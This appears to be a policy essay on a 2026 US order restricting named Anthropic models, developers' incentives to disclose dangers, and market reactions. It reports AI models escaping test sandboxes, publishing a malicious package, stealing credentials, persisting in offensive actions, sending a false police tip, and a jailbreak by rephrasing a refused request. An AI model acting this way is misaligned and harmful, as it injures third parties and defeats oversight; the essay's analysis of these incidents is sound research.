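Cunningham and Kao found that after the release, applications for new devices fell by 19% in the affected markets compared with others. The newer version, *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026), reports a 17% fall. Companies reacted mainly to what they learned about their competitors' products, and much less to no longer being able to hide problems with their own. The devices they did introduce were safer and of higher quality, so the drop in innovation may have been partly good for patients.

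People who volunteer information get more protection in aviation. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report incidents to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally doesn't fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if that person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crashes or crimes.

Companies are protected differently, through confidentiality. The U.S. Code bars the FAA from publishing safety information that it receives voluntarily, and in 2024 Congress told the agency to review whether its voluntary programmes had enough protection from disclosure. Confidentiality does not give companies immunity, because the FAA can still ground an aircraft based on what it learns from a confidential report.

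These protections probably bring in reports that the FAA would otherwise never see, though it is hard to know how many because nobody can count unreported incidents. The protections also did little to help with MCAS. Pilots could report to NASA's system throughout, but before the first crash most 737-8 pilots did not know the software existed.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier models

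An FAA order is easy to apply partly because everybody agrees on what a Boeing 737-8 is. A frontier model's name identifies it less precisely, because the developer can change the model's safeguards without renaming it or getting anyone's approval.

The FAA also had its own engineers and a file on the aircraft before the crashes. The United States has no real equivalent for frontier models, since developers show the government their models voluntarily and Lutnick had to rely on export law. Even a permanent regulator may still act late. Despite its engineers and an estimate of 15 crashes, the FAA grounded the 737-8 later than much of the world did.

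Boeing could read the standards its aircraft had to meet, and it saw the proposed repair directive three months before the final one. AI developers have many tests, including AISI's cyber suite, but Lutnick never said what result would trigger a restriction or end one. Faults in aircraft are also easier to see. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after battery fires that had killed nobody, nobody disputed that the fires had happened. By contrast, whether a model has a dangerous capability can depend on who is prompting it and how hard they try.

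The American order came furthest from meeting the condition of equal treatment. The FAA named only Boeing's models in 2019 because the fault was in Boeing's design, and under the same test it could have issued a directive against an Airbus with the same fault. Commerce restricted neither GPT-5.5 nor Kimi K2.7, although in Anthropic's tests both had matched Fable 5 on the reported flaws.

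## Whether naming models discourages developers from disclosing dangers

Officials usually know far less about a frontier model than the FAA knows about an aircraft, unless the developer tells them. The developer decides separately whether to test for a dangerous capability, whether to tell the government what it found, and whether to publish the findings. The threat of a named-model order could affect each decision differently. A company might keep publishing system cards but drop the test most likely to alarm officials, or it might test thoroughly and share the results only with the government.

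Outsiders can see what a company publishes, but they rarely see what it tells officials, and they have almost no way to detect that a test was never run. Yet a missing test does the most damage, because then even the company doesn't know about the danger.

### The deterrence argument

The argument that naming models discourages disclosure has three premises, each partly true: disclosing a danger makes an order more likely, an order harms the developer, and hiding the danger will probably work.

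Some people blamed Anthropic's warnings for the June order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, who thought Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" had caused the order. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, agreed that the company had invited controls, though he also called the order a significant escalation. Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models.

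But it isn't clear that Anthropic's publications caused the order. By most accounts, the immediate trigger was Amazon's report, and suspected Chinese access may also have contributed. Commerce also left GPT-5.5 alone, despite that model's strong published results. Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon makes the case harder to interpret. If officials wanted a reason to act against Anthropic, they could have cited its warnings, but they might have ignored the same warnings from a company they liked.

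The cost of being named is easier to establish. Anthropic lost worldwide sales of its two best models for eighteen days while its rivals kept selling theirs. A developer has less to fear from disclosing a danger before a launch than after one, because an order against an unreleased model mostly causes delay, while an order against a model already on sale takes it away from customers.

Developers cannot easily hide what a public model can do, since customers, rivals and government testers can all try it. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and it publishes embarrassing results. Euronext reported that AISI ran one fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, 17 by Anthropic's agent and two by OpenAI's. Developers can much more easily hide the abilities of a model that only employees use, or an incident that the victim has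 not noticed.

Employees and testing contractors would still know about dangers that a developer didn't disclose. The European Commission has a tool for whistleblowers, and at the end of July it was adding 38 people to its AI Office, according to Fortune (2026).

### A worked example

Suppose a developer finds that its model can break into well-protected systems. Publishing the result is worth 5 to the company, because it builds trust and attracts customers who want a capable model. But publishing also brings a 20% chance of an order that would cost the company 100, which is an expected loss of 20. On average, publishing leaves the company 15 worse off.

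If the developer hides the result, there is a 10% chance that somebody exposes it. The government then fines the developer 50 for concealment and has a 50% chance of also issuing the order, so the developer loses an average of 50 + 50 = 100 if exposed. Hiding is therefore worth 10% of −100, or −10, so the developer hides.

The developer would publish instead once the chance of exposure passed 15%. At 30%, hiding is worth −30, and publishing, at −15, is clearly better. But a developer that never ran the test has nothing to conceal and pays no fine. If an outsider discovers the capability, that developer faces only the 50% chance of the order. With a 30% chance of discovery, it expects −15, the same as the developer that tested and published.

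| Chance of exposure | Test and publish | Test and hide | Never test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −15 | −10 | −5 |
| 15% | −15 | −15 | −7.5 |
| 30% | −15 | −30 | −15 |

A bigger fine for concealment would lower every number in the "test and hide" column but leave the last column unchanged, so it would not deter developers from skipping the tests.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out some good reasons to test. A developer that tests may find that its model lacks the capability, and could then publish that reassuring result. It also needs to know what the model can do in order to build safeguards and sell the product. A developer is therefore most tempted not to test when it already suspects that its model has the capability and can sell the model without finding out.

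The developer could also tell only the government. Suppose this does nothing for its reputation but carries just an 8% chance of an order. Telling officials is then worth −8, which is better than hiding the danger with a 10% chance of exposure. This works only if the developer believes officials are less likely to react badly to a private warning than to a public one. The June order gives developers reason to doubt that, since by most accounts Amazon's finding reached the White House in a private call. Anthropic had nothing comparable to the partial protection from penalties that pilots get when they report incidents to NASA.

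An equally strict rule that named no model would also restrict rivals with the same capability, so the developer would lose fewer customers to them. If that reduced the developer's loss under a restriction from 100 to 60 and left the chances unchanged, publishing would be worth −7 and hiding −8. The developer would narrowly prefer publishing to hiding, but never testing, at −3, would still be best.

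If a general rule automatically restricted every model known to have the capability, publishing would be worth 5 − 60 = −55, while hiding would be worth −11 at a 10% chance of exposure. So a rule that relies on developers' own test results can discourage disclosure even more than a named order, unless somebody else also runs the tests.

### Why silence can look like bad news

Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed why silence may not help a seller who knows more about a product than buyers do.

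Suppose five developers have models with danger ratings of 1, the safest, through 5. Officials assume that any silent developer has an average model, rated 3. The developers rated 1 and 2 publish, because their models are safer than officials assume. The average among the silent developers rises to 4, so the developer rated 3 publishes too. The average then rises to 4.5, which gives the developer rated 4 a reason to publish. Only the developer rated 5 stays silent, so everyone can infer that its model is the most dangerous.

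This result depends on strong assumptions. Publishing must cost nothing, outsiders must be able to check the results, and everyone must know that each developer has a result to publish. Officials must also treat silence as the worst result. If they act only on evidence about a particular model, a developer can safely stay silent even when everyone suspects why.

The assumption that everyone has a result fails when testing is optional. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite conclude that a duty to disclose can then lead to less information. Suppose testing is cheap. If the law does not require sellers to publish results, buyers will suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding something, so sellers end up testing and publishing. If the law instead requires every seller that tests to publish, a silent seller can truthfully say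 that it never tested. Buyers believe it, because hiding a result would be illegal, and some sellers then choose not to test.

Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) adds the cost of testing. Because testing is cheap for some sellers and expensive for others, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or never tested. In Shavell's model, a duty to disclose reduces testing because sellers can no longer hide bad results. He didn't think this was necessarily harmful, since sellers who are allowed to hide bad results tend to test more than is socially worthwhile. That reasoning probably doesn't apply to dangerous capabilities. Most people hacked with an AI model aren't its customers, so the developer's private incentive to test is probably too weak rather than too strong.

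In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell asked how to get people to report their own violations. If a polluter has a 10% chance of being caught and fined 1,000, its expected fine is 100. The government can offer a fine of just under 100 to any polluter that comes forward. This deters pollution about as well as before, but polluters now report themselves, and the government saves the cost of investigating them.

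In the worked example, the government would have to cut the chance of an order after publication from 20% to below 15%. That is harder than reducing a fine. An order is meant to keep people away from a dangerous model, so officials can't sensibly promise to leave such a model on sale just because its developer was honest. But they can promise not to fine the developer, and they can give it time to fix the problem before restricting the model. They can also take self-reporting into account when deciding how long a restriction lasts.

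### Laws that require disclosure

Several laws now limit what frontier developers can keep secret. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of the risk assessments they made under that framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, where dangers are easiest to hide. The state may keep these summaries out of public records.

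SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But most kinds of incident it covers involve death or injury, so a developer whose model breaks into another company's servers may not have to report the break-in.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the cost of losing a leading model. In the worked example, the fine for concealment was half the cost of the order. Without the fine, the developer would keep hiding the danger until the chance of exposure passed 30% instead of 15%.

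New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but stricter in places. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million.

SB 53 only indirectly addresses developers' failure to look for dangers. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so it can't silently skip a test it committed to there. But it can change the framework if it publishes the change and a justification.

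The EU comes closest to requiring developers to look for dangers in their models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to comply. A signatory gives the AI Office a report on each such model before selling it in the EU. If the model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory has five days to send a first report. Developers still choose many of the tests, but they can't legally skip testing altogether.

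The United States had begun to require disclosure under a 2023 order from President Biden, by which the Commerce Department was to collect the results of developers' attempts to break their own most powerful models. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, as Just Security notes. When officials became alarmed about Fable 5, they had no routine legal way to require its test results.

### GPT-5.6 and the private route to officials

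OpenAI was about to release a new model when the government restricted Anthropic's. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A preview of the model began the next day with around 20 companies.

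OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities and launch plans in advance, and it told them who the preview customers were. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hackers. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news". The administration cleared a wider release by July 8, according to a report that the Center for American Progress cites.

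The Center for American Progress sees Commerce's use of export controls on Anthropic as an "implicit threat" to every other developer, and doubts that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary. That seems plausible, but if the threat worked, it made OpenAI cooperate more closely with officials before launch, whereas the deterrence argument predicts that developers will disclose less in private. OpenAI also described the preview as part of its ongoing work with the government, so it might have shared the same information without any order.

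The delay after the developer showed officials the model was less than two weeks, which is annoying but tolerable. In the longer term, developers could come to expect officials to hold models back for months, which would give them a stronger reason to share only what they had to.

### System cards and Astra

OpenAI did not stop publishing alarming results after June 12. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, described targeted tests of hacking and biology skills, and the GPT-5.6 card covered the same two areas. OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as "High" in both areas, one level below "Critical", which is the highest level in its safety framework. It also disclosed that the strongest version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text. Publishing that comparison was fairly bold, because an official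 had just said that Mythos set the threshold for government action.

A sceptic could reply that a "High" rating was convenient for OpenAI two weeks after the order. OpenAI reported that Sol found bugs and building blocks for attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete exploit on its own "under the conditions tested". The company chose those conditions and the definition of "Critical".

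OpenAI's next major model is better evidence because the company announced the bad result. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. A model is at this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and Axios reported the news the same day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

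On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100% on the exploit-writing test. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

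No publicly known export order has named Astra. If developers had concluded from what happened in June that frank statements about hacking ability lead to orders, they would have avoided a statement like this.

OpenAI's disclosure is limited evidence of how naming models affects developers' willingness to report dangers. Astra was unreleased, so OpenAI had fewer customers to lose. The company announced its safeguards along with the danger, which may have made government action less likely. It also had to slow the model's development under its own framework, and such a delay is hard to explain without giving the reason. A developer already in a dispute with the administration might have chosen not to disclose.

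OpenAI has been less open about an unreleased model that, according to Fortune (2026), played a key role in a break-in at another firm in July. The company has not publicly named the model, which it has since deactivated. Regulators would find it harder to restrict an unnamed model by name, but the reason it has no public name may be innocent, since developers use many internal models that never get one.

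### The break-ins that developers reported in July and August

That break-in became public on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It described the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

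Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had left a connection open. Anthropic found the incidents on July 24, notified the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

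One of the models was Mythos 5, which Commerce had stopped restricting a month earlier. While looking for a way into a fictional company, it had uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

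Anthropic therefore had an unusually strong reason not to disclose that Mythos 5 had attacked third parties, because Lutnick had reserved the right to restrict the model again. The company published the admission even though concealment had a good chance of working, since neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by then had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic may have disclosed partly because it had promised in June to report malicious activity and to tell the government quickly about serious misuse, although neither promise clearly covered accidents in its own tests. OpenAI had also disclosed first, which probably made Anthropic's disclosure less damaging. And once Anthropic had decided to warn the three victims, it could no longer count on secrecy.

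Anthropic later published details that made its position worse. In July it had blamed the incidents more on the test set-up than on the models' behaviour, calling them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In a follow-up, it called Claude's actions misaligned, though within a narrow scope. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic released the transcript for others to study.

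Anthropic also looked harder for problems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated searches through transcripts from recent tests of unreleased models, which found more faulty test environments but no further break-ins at outside organisations. Meta also disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked a third party's system during outside testing. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentions the case alongside a proposed "AI Kill Switch" bill.

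The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, two months before the order. The evidence was in the company's transcripts, but nobody searched for it until a rival's announcement prompted them to. So even developers with no fear of being named can, for ordinary reasons, fail to look for incidents.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents on October 9. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have, and got around limits on access to public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide.

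Anthropic privately briefed the White House and notified each agency, but it did not name the agencies in its public report because some of them had asked it not to. A State Department official disclosed that a model under test had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The department processed none of them, and it heard about them from Anthropic only on October 8, the day before the public report. It is hard to say whether Anthropic was slow to find the applications or slow to report them without knowing when it found them.

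In response, the White House's AI task force said that all AI companies must now report and fix security incidents involving their models, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes this as the task force's first "action" and says that the visa applications prompted it. The statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement, so its practical force is doubtful. But it gave the company that had come forward the same duty as rivals that had said nothing. If governments usually reacted this way, a developer would have much less reason to fear disclosure.

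Anthropic itself cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This makes accidents less likely but may make the tests less informative. In July, the company had written that internet access makes tests more realistic and that the field needed to weigh this against the risk. Some reduction in testing may therefore come from the danger of the tests themselves.

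### The European investigations

European officials have been tougher on the same companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission on their July break-ins (Foo, 2026). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2. By mid-October, it had decided that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent them formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

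On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and the companies could face fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

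The best evidence so far for the deterrence argument is that two companies volunteered damaging information and may now face penalties for what it showed. This would not be the first such case in Europe, since Italian officials used OpenAI's own warnings to users against the company after the 2023 data leak.

Still, the Commission might have investigated this conduct however it found out. Its first requests also went beyond these two companies. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Meta disclosed a similar break-in and does not appear in the reported plan, so disclosure does not automatically lead to an investigation. These cases would also enforce a general law that binds the companies' rivals too, and a fine wouldn't take a named model off the market.

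The legal basis is uncertain too. The AI Act exempts research, and both break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the companies could still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the law covers this. If the Commission wins that argument, developers will have a stronger duty to contain their tests, but they may also conclude that a test that goes wrong creates legal trouble they could have avoided by not testing.

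How the Commission sets any fine will matter a lot for later disclosures. For most violations of the AI Act, the authorities must consider whether the company reported the problem itself. The article on fines for general-purpose models doesn't require this. It does require fines to be proportionate, so the Commission could still reduce the fine for a company that came forward. Kaplow and Shavell's argument suggests that the Commission should announce such reductions in advance.

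### What would count as evidence of a chill

If naming models discourages developers from disclosing dangers, the effect should show up in system cards. Developers would drop tests they used to report, describe results more vaguely, or wait longer between finding a problem and announcing it. The known delays are short so far. OpenAI took a day to announce its first conclusion about Astra, and Anthropic disclosed the July break-ins six days after finding them. But the companies chose to give these dates, and the October incidents took longer to come out.

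If developers were disclosing less to officials in private, one sign would be officials learning from outsiders about dangers the developers already knew of. Amazon's report doesn't fit this pattern well, because Amazon told Anthropic promptly and the government heard within days. Outside researchers might also become reluctant to report jailbreaks if they thought a report could take a useful model off the market. Anthropic says it has tried to encourage such reports by opening a programme on the bug-reporting site HackerOne, where researchers can submit ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The number of serious submissions would help show whether researchers are reluctant, but Anthropic would have to publish it.

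Reduced testing would be the hardest to detect. The clearest sign would be an internal message or a whistleblower's account showing that staff avoided a test because they feared an order. A weaker sign would be AISI or another outside tester repeatedly finding capabilities that developers had missed in their own models.

There is no good evidence yet of any of these three effects. Since June, OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of the most damaging findings that any developer has released about its own models, including one about a model that Commerce had just restricted. This counts against the strong claim that fear of an order stops developers from disclosing dangers at all.

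This evidence does not rule out a weaker version of the claim that naming models discourages disclosure. It covers only a few companies over about six months, and the Hugging Face break-in put pressure on all of them to speak at the same time. SB 53 and the EU's rules also pushed them towards disclosure, so they might have published even more without the order. A better test would check whether American developers' system cards became less complete after June 12 relative to those of Chinese developers, whom an order like Lutnick's can barely affect. That comparison would still cover only tests that developers ran and chose to report.

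## What naming a model tells customers, investors and rivals

Most people who heard about the June order could not check Fable 5's capabilities or Commerce's reasons for choosing it, so they drew conclusions from the order itself. Economists call an act like this a signal because others use it to infer something they cannot see.

When an order names a model, people may conclude that the model is exceptionally capable, that its safeguards are weak, that customers can't count on its supply, or that the government dislikes its maker. Several of these conclusions can be true at once, but they lead people to do quite different things.

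### Four readings of one order

A company that wants the strongest tool for finding flaws in its own software might treat the order as official certification of the model's quality, and so might investors. A foreign intelligence service deciding which model to steal could reason the same way. Rivals can also advertise their products by comparing them to the named model. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a personal website's article about the market while the order was in force, gives two examples. The founder of the Chinese company 360 called its new model "China's version of Mythos". OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, offered "Fable-level performance at half the price". Mythos had been famous since April, though, so the order only partly explains these effects.

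If people read the order as proof of weak safeguards, a bank might delay a purchase, an insurer might charge more, and a hacker might start looking for jailbreaks. Whether they read it that way depends on what they imagine the jailbreak was. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws, plus code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to review the code for security problems. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code" instead. A customer who knew only that the government had restricted the model on national security grounds would probably have imagined something much worse.

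Unreliable supply matters most to businesses that have built a model into their own products, especially abroad. They can keep a second supplier ready or avoid the named developer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check AI users' nationality. Even Anthropic could not predict how long customers would have to wait. Herrera and Nolan reported that, about a week into the order, an Anthropic executive told reporters in Seoul the company was "very confident" the models would return "in the coming days". Fable 5 did not return for almost two more weeks.

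If the order shows that officials dislike Anthropic, government contractors have a reason to avoid the company, and other developers have a reason to stay on good terms with the White House. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the case told Axios. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or trying to crush a company they disliked.

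An equally strict rule that named no specific model would reveal much less about any one developer's safeguards or political standing. But it would give foreign customers more reason to worry about supply, because they might have no American frontier model left to switch to.

### What an order reveals about capability

How much an order reveals about a model depends on how the regulator chose the model. Suppose exactly one of five frontier models is exceptionally dangerous, but outsiders don't know which. Before any order, each model has a 0.2 chance of being that one.

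Now suppose the regulator tests all five. It names and restricts the exceptional model with a probability of 0.8 and, because tests are imperfect, any other model with a probability of 0.05. A given model has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance of being both exceptional and named, and a 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 chance of being ordinary and named. If the regulator names a model, the chance that it is exceptional therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8, so customers and investors can learn a great deal from the order.

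If the regulator instead acts on whichever complaint arrives, the probability of an order might be 0.3 for an exceptional model and 0.2 for any other. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.16), or about 0.27, that a named model is exceptional, only slightly above the initial 0.2.

The regulator's method also affects what people can infer about the models it leaves alone:

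| How the regulator chooses | Chance that a named model is exceptional | Chance that an unnamed model is exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| Tests all five | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Follows complaints | 0.27 | 0.18 |

A model's absence from an order is reassuring if the regulator tests every model, but it means almost nothing if the regulator only investigates complaints. In that case, a customer who switches from the named model to a rival may be no safer.

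These probabilities are invented, but in June it was unclear which method lay behind the decision. Kessler testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation, while most press accounts traced it to Amazon's report. Someone who thought the two methods equally likely would put the chance that the named model was exceptional at about 0.52, so reasonable people could disagree about what the order meant.

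Lutnick could have reduced this confusion by listing the models the department had tested against the same standard, without revealing the tests themselves.

### When rivals report a model's flaws

Competitors are good at finding flaws in each other's models because they have skilled researchers, plenty of computing power and an incentive to look hard. Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch. A regulator that ignored competitors' reports would lose some of the best testing available.

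An order against one model sends its customers to the others, so a company may complain about whichever model is taking its customers and exaggerate what it found. If complaints depended only on a model's popularity, and popularity were unrelated to danger, an order based on complaints would provide no evidence about capability, and the figure of 0.27 would fall back to 0.2.

Naming one model in an order, however strict or lenient the order is, can tempt rivals to exaggerate that model's flaws. A general rule reduces this temptation, because a company that exaggerates a common flaw might get its own model restricted too.

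Nobody has publicly identified the other companies that called officials before the June order, so outsiders can't tell whether they were worried customers or competitors hoping to gain. If any of them sold rival models, they faced little risk of the same restriction. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* cites a report by The Information that the government was unlikely to extend it to other labs.

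Amazon competes with Anthropic, but it also owns part of the company, supplies the chips on which Anthropic trains and runs its models, and sells those models through its cloud. Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the quarter before the order, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon then raised the recorded value of its stake by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

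Amazon's accusation could cost Amazon billions, so it is more believable than one from a company that could only gain. Amazon also told Anthropic about the flaw before telling the government, which a company trying to sabotage Anthropic would be unlikely to do.

But this argument works only if Amazon expected its report to hurt its own interests. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to export controls. If he thought officials would simply ask Anthropic for a fix, he would have seen little risk in speaking up. Amazon also had reasons to speak up that had little to do with how serious the flaw was. It could have faced blame if someone used Fable 5 in an attack through its cloud, and it wants to remain a company that governments consult about security.

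Regulators can benefit from rivals' reports while limiting abuse. They could show each report to the accused developer immediately. They could also require the reporting company to declare its financial interests and try the same technique on its own models and a few others before anyone acts on the report. If officials had asked Amazon for that comparison on June 11, they would have known before the order whether the problem was unique to Fable 5. Anthropic published its own comparison only on the day Commerce withdrew the controls.

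### Where customers went

The most detailed figures on switching come from OpenRouter, which records how many tokens (short pieces of text) each model processes. *Quantitative Analysis* used them to calculate each developer's weekly share of traffic. These are the figures for five of them:

| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Zhipu (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
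| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

The article concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points from its peak and that Zhipu, now Z.ai, gained most of them. If so, the US order against Anthropic helped a Chinese developer that the Commerce Department had put on its Entity List the year before.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. Anthropic had lost only 1.5 points since the week before Fable 5 came out, while DeepSeek had lost 6.8 and Google 3.2 without any order against them. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after Lutnick's letter, with freely downloadable weights and a price about a tenth of Fable 5's. A release like that would have taken customers from everyone, with or without an order. Anthropic's traffic also rose, from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week of June to about 5.6 trillion in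 the last.

The article is also not quite right that Zhipu rose from zero. Its own daily figures show an older GLM model processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of OpenRouter's traffic.

Chinese models were already growing fast on OpenRouter. Asplund found in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open-source models had gone from a small fraction of the platform's usage in March to more than half. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since OpenAI has a tiny share there.

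Business spending, by contrast, suggests that American companies had not concluded that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported figures from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending on AI. Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points to 43.5% in July, the month Fable 5 returned, while OpenAI's rose by only 0.23 points to 39.7%.

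Ramp also found that 6.1% of businesses that spent money on AI were paying for platforms that serve open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January. In mid-June, Gordon suggested in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order might give such models a big boost. The order may have contributed to the rise, but the comparison starts five months before it, and at least one company that switched gave a different reason. Thomson Reuters moved some document-review work from Claude to a model it had adapted from Alibaba's open Qwen model. Its technology chief said companies could get useful results at lower cost without ever-larger models.

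Ramp's figures cover American businesses, which never needed a license to use Fable 5. Customers abroad had the best reason to leave, but there is no comparable public data on them.

Some customers were annoyed with Anthropic, only partly because of the order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints in July that the restored model blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. The extra coding restrictions came from the classifier Anthropic had added to get the controls lifted. But users also objected to a plan, which Commerce had not asked for, to let subscribers spend only half their usage allowance on Fable 5 and charge them separately for more.

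### Anthropic's revenue and share offering

Anthropic had confidentially filed on June 1 to sell shares to the public, days after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. At the time, it expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Its actual revenue was about $11.5 billion, according to offering documents cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The company beat its forecast even though it lost its two best models for the last eighteen days of the quarter.

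Anthropic's annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) also kept rising, from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*.

Growth then slowed. Revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, but in the third it rose 45% from the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of recent Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and possibly the time of year. He also mentions Fable's data-retention rules, which Anthropic had adopted before the order. The order may have slowed growth as well, but the other causes could explain the figures without it.

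Forecasters expected the order to damage Anthropic's valuation more than it seems to have done. During the restriction, the forecasting firm FutureSearch estimated that the company could be worth about $627 billion within 90 days in a bad scenario. It raised that figure to about $720 billion when Commerce lifted the controls, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Its central forecast for the share offering became a few weeks earlier, moving from December to November.

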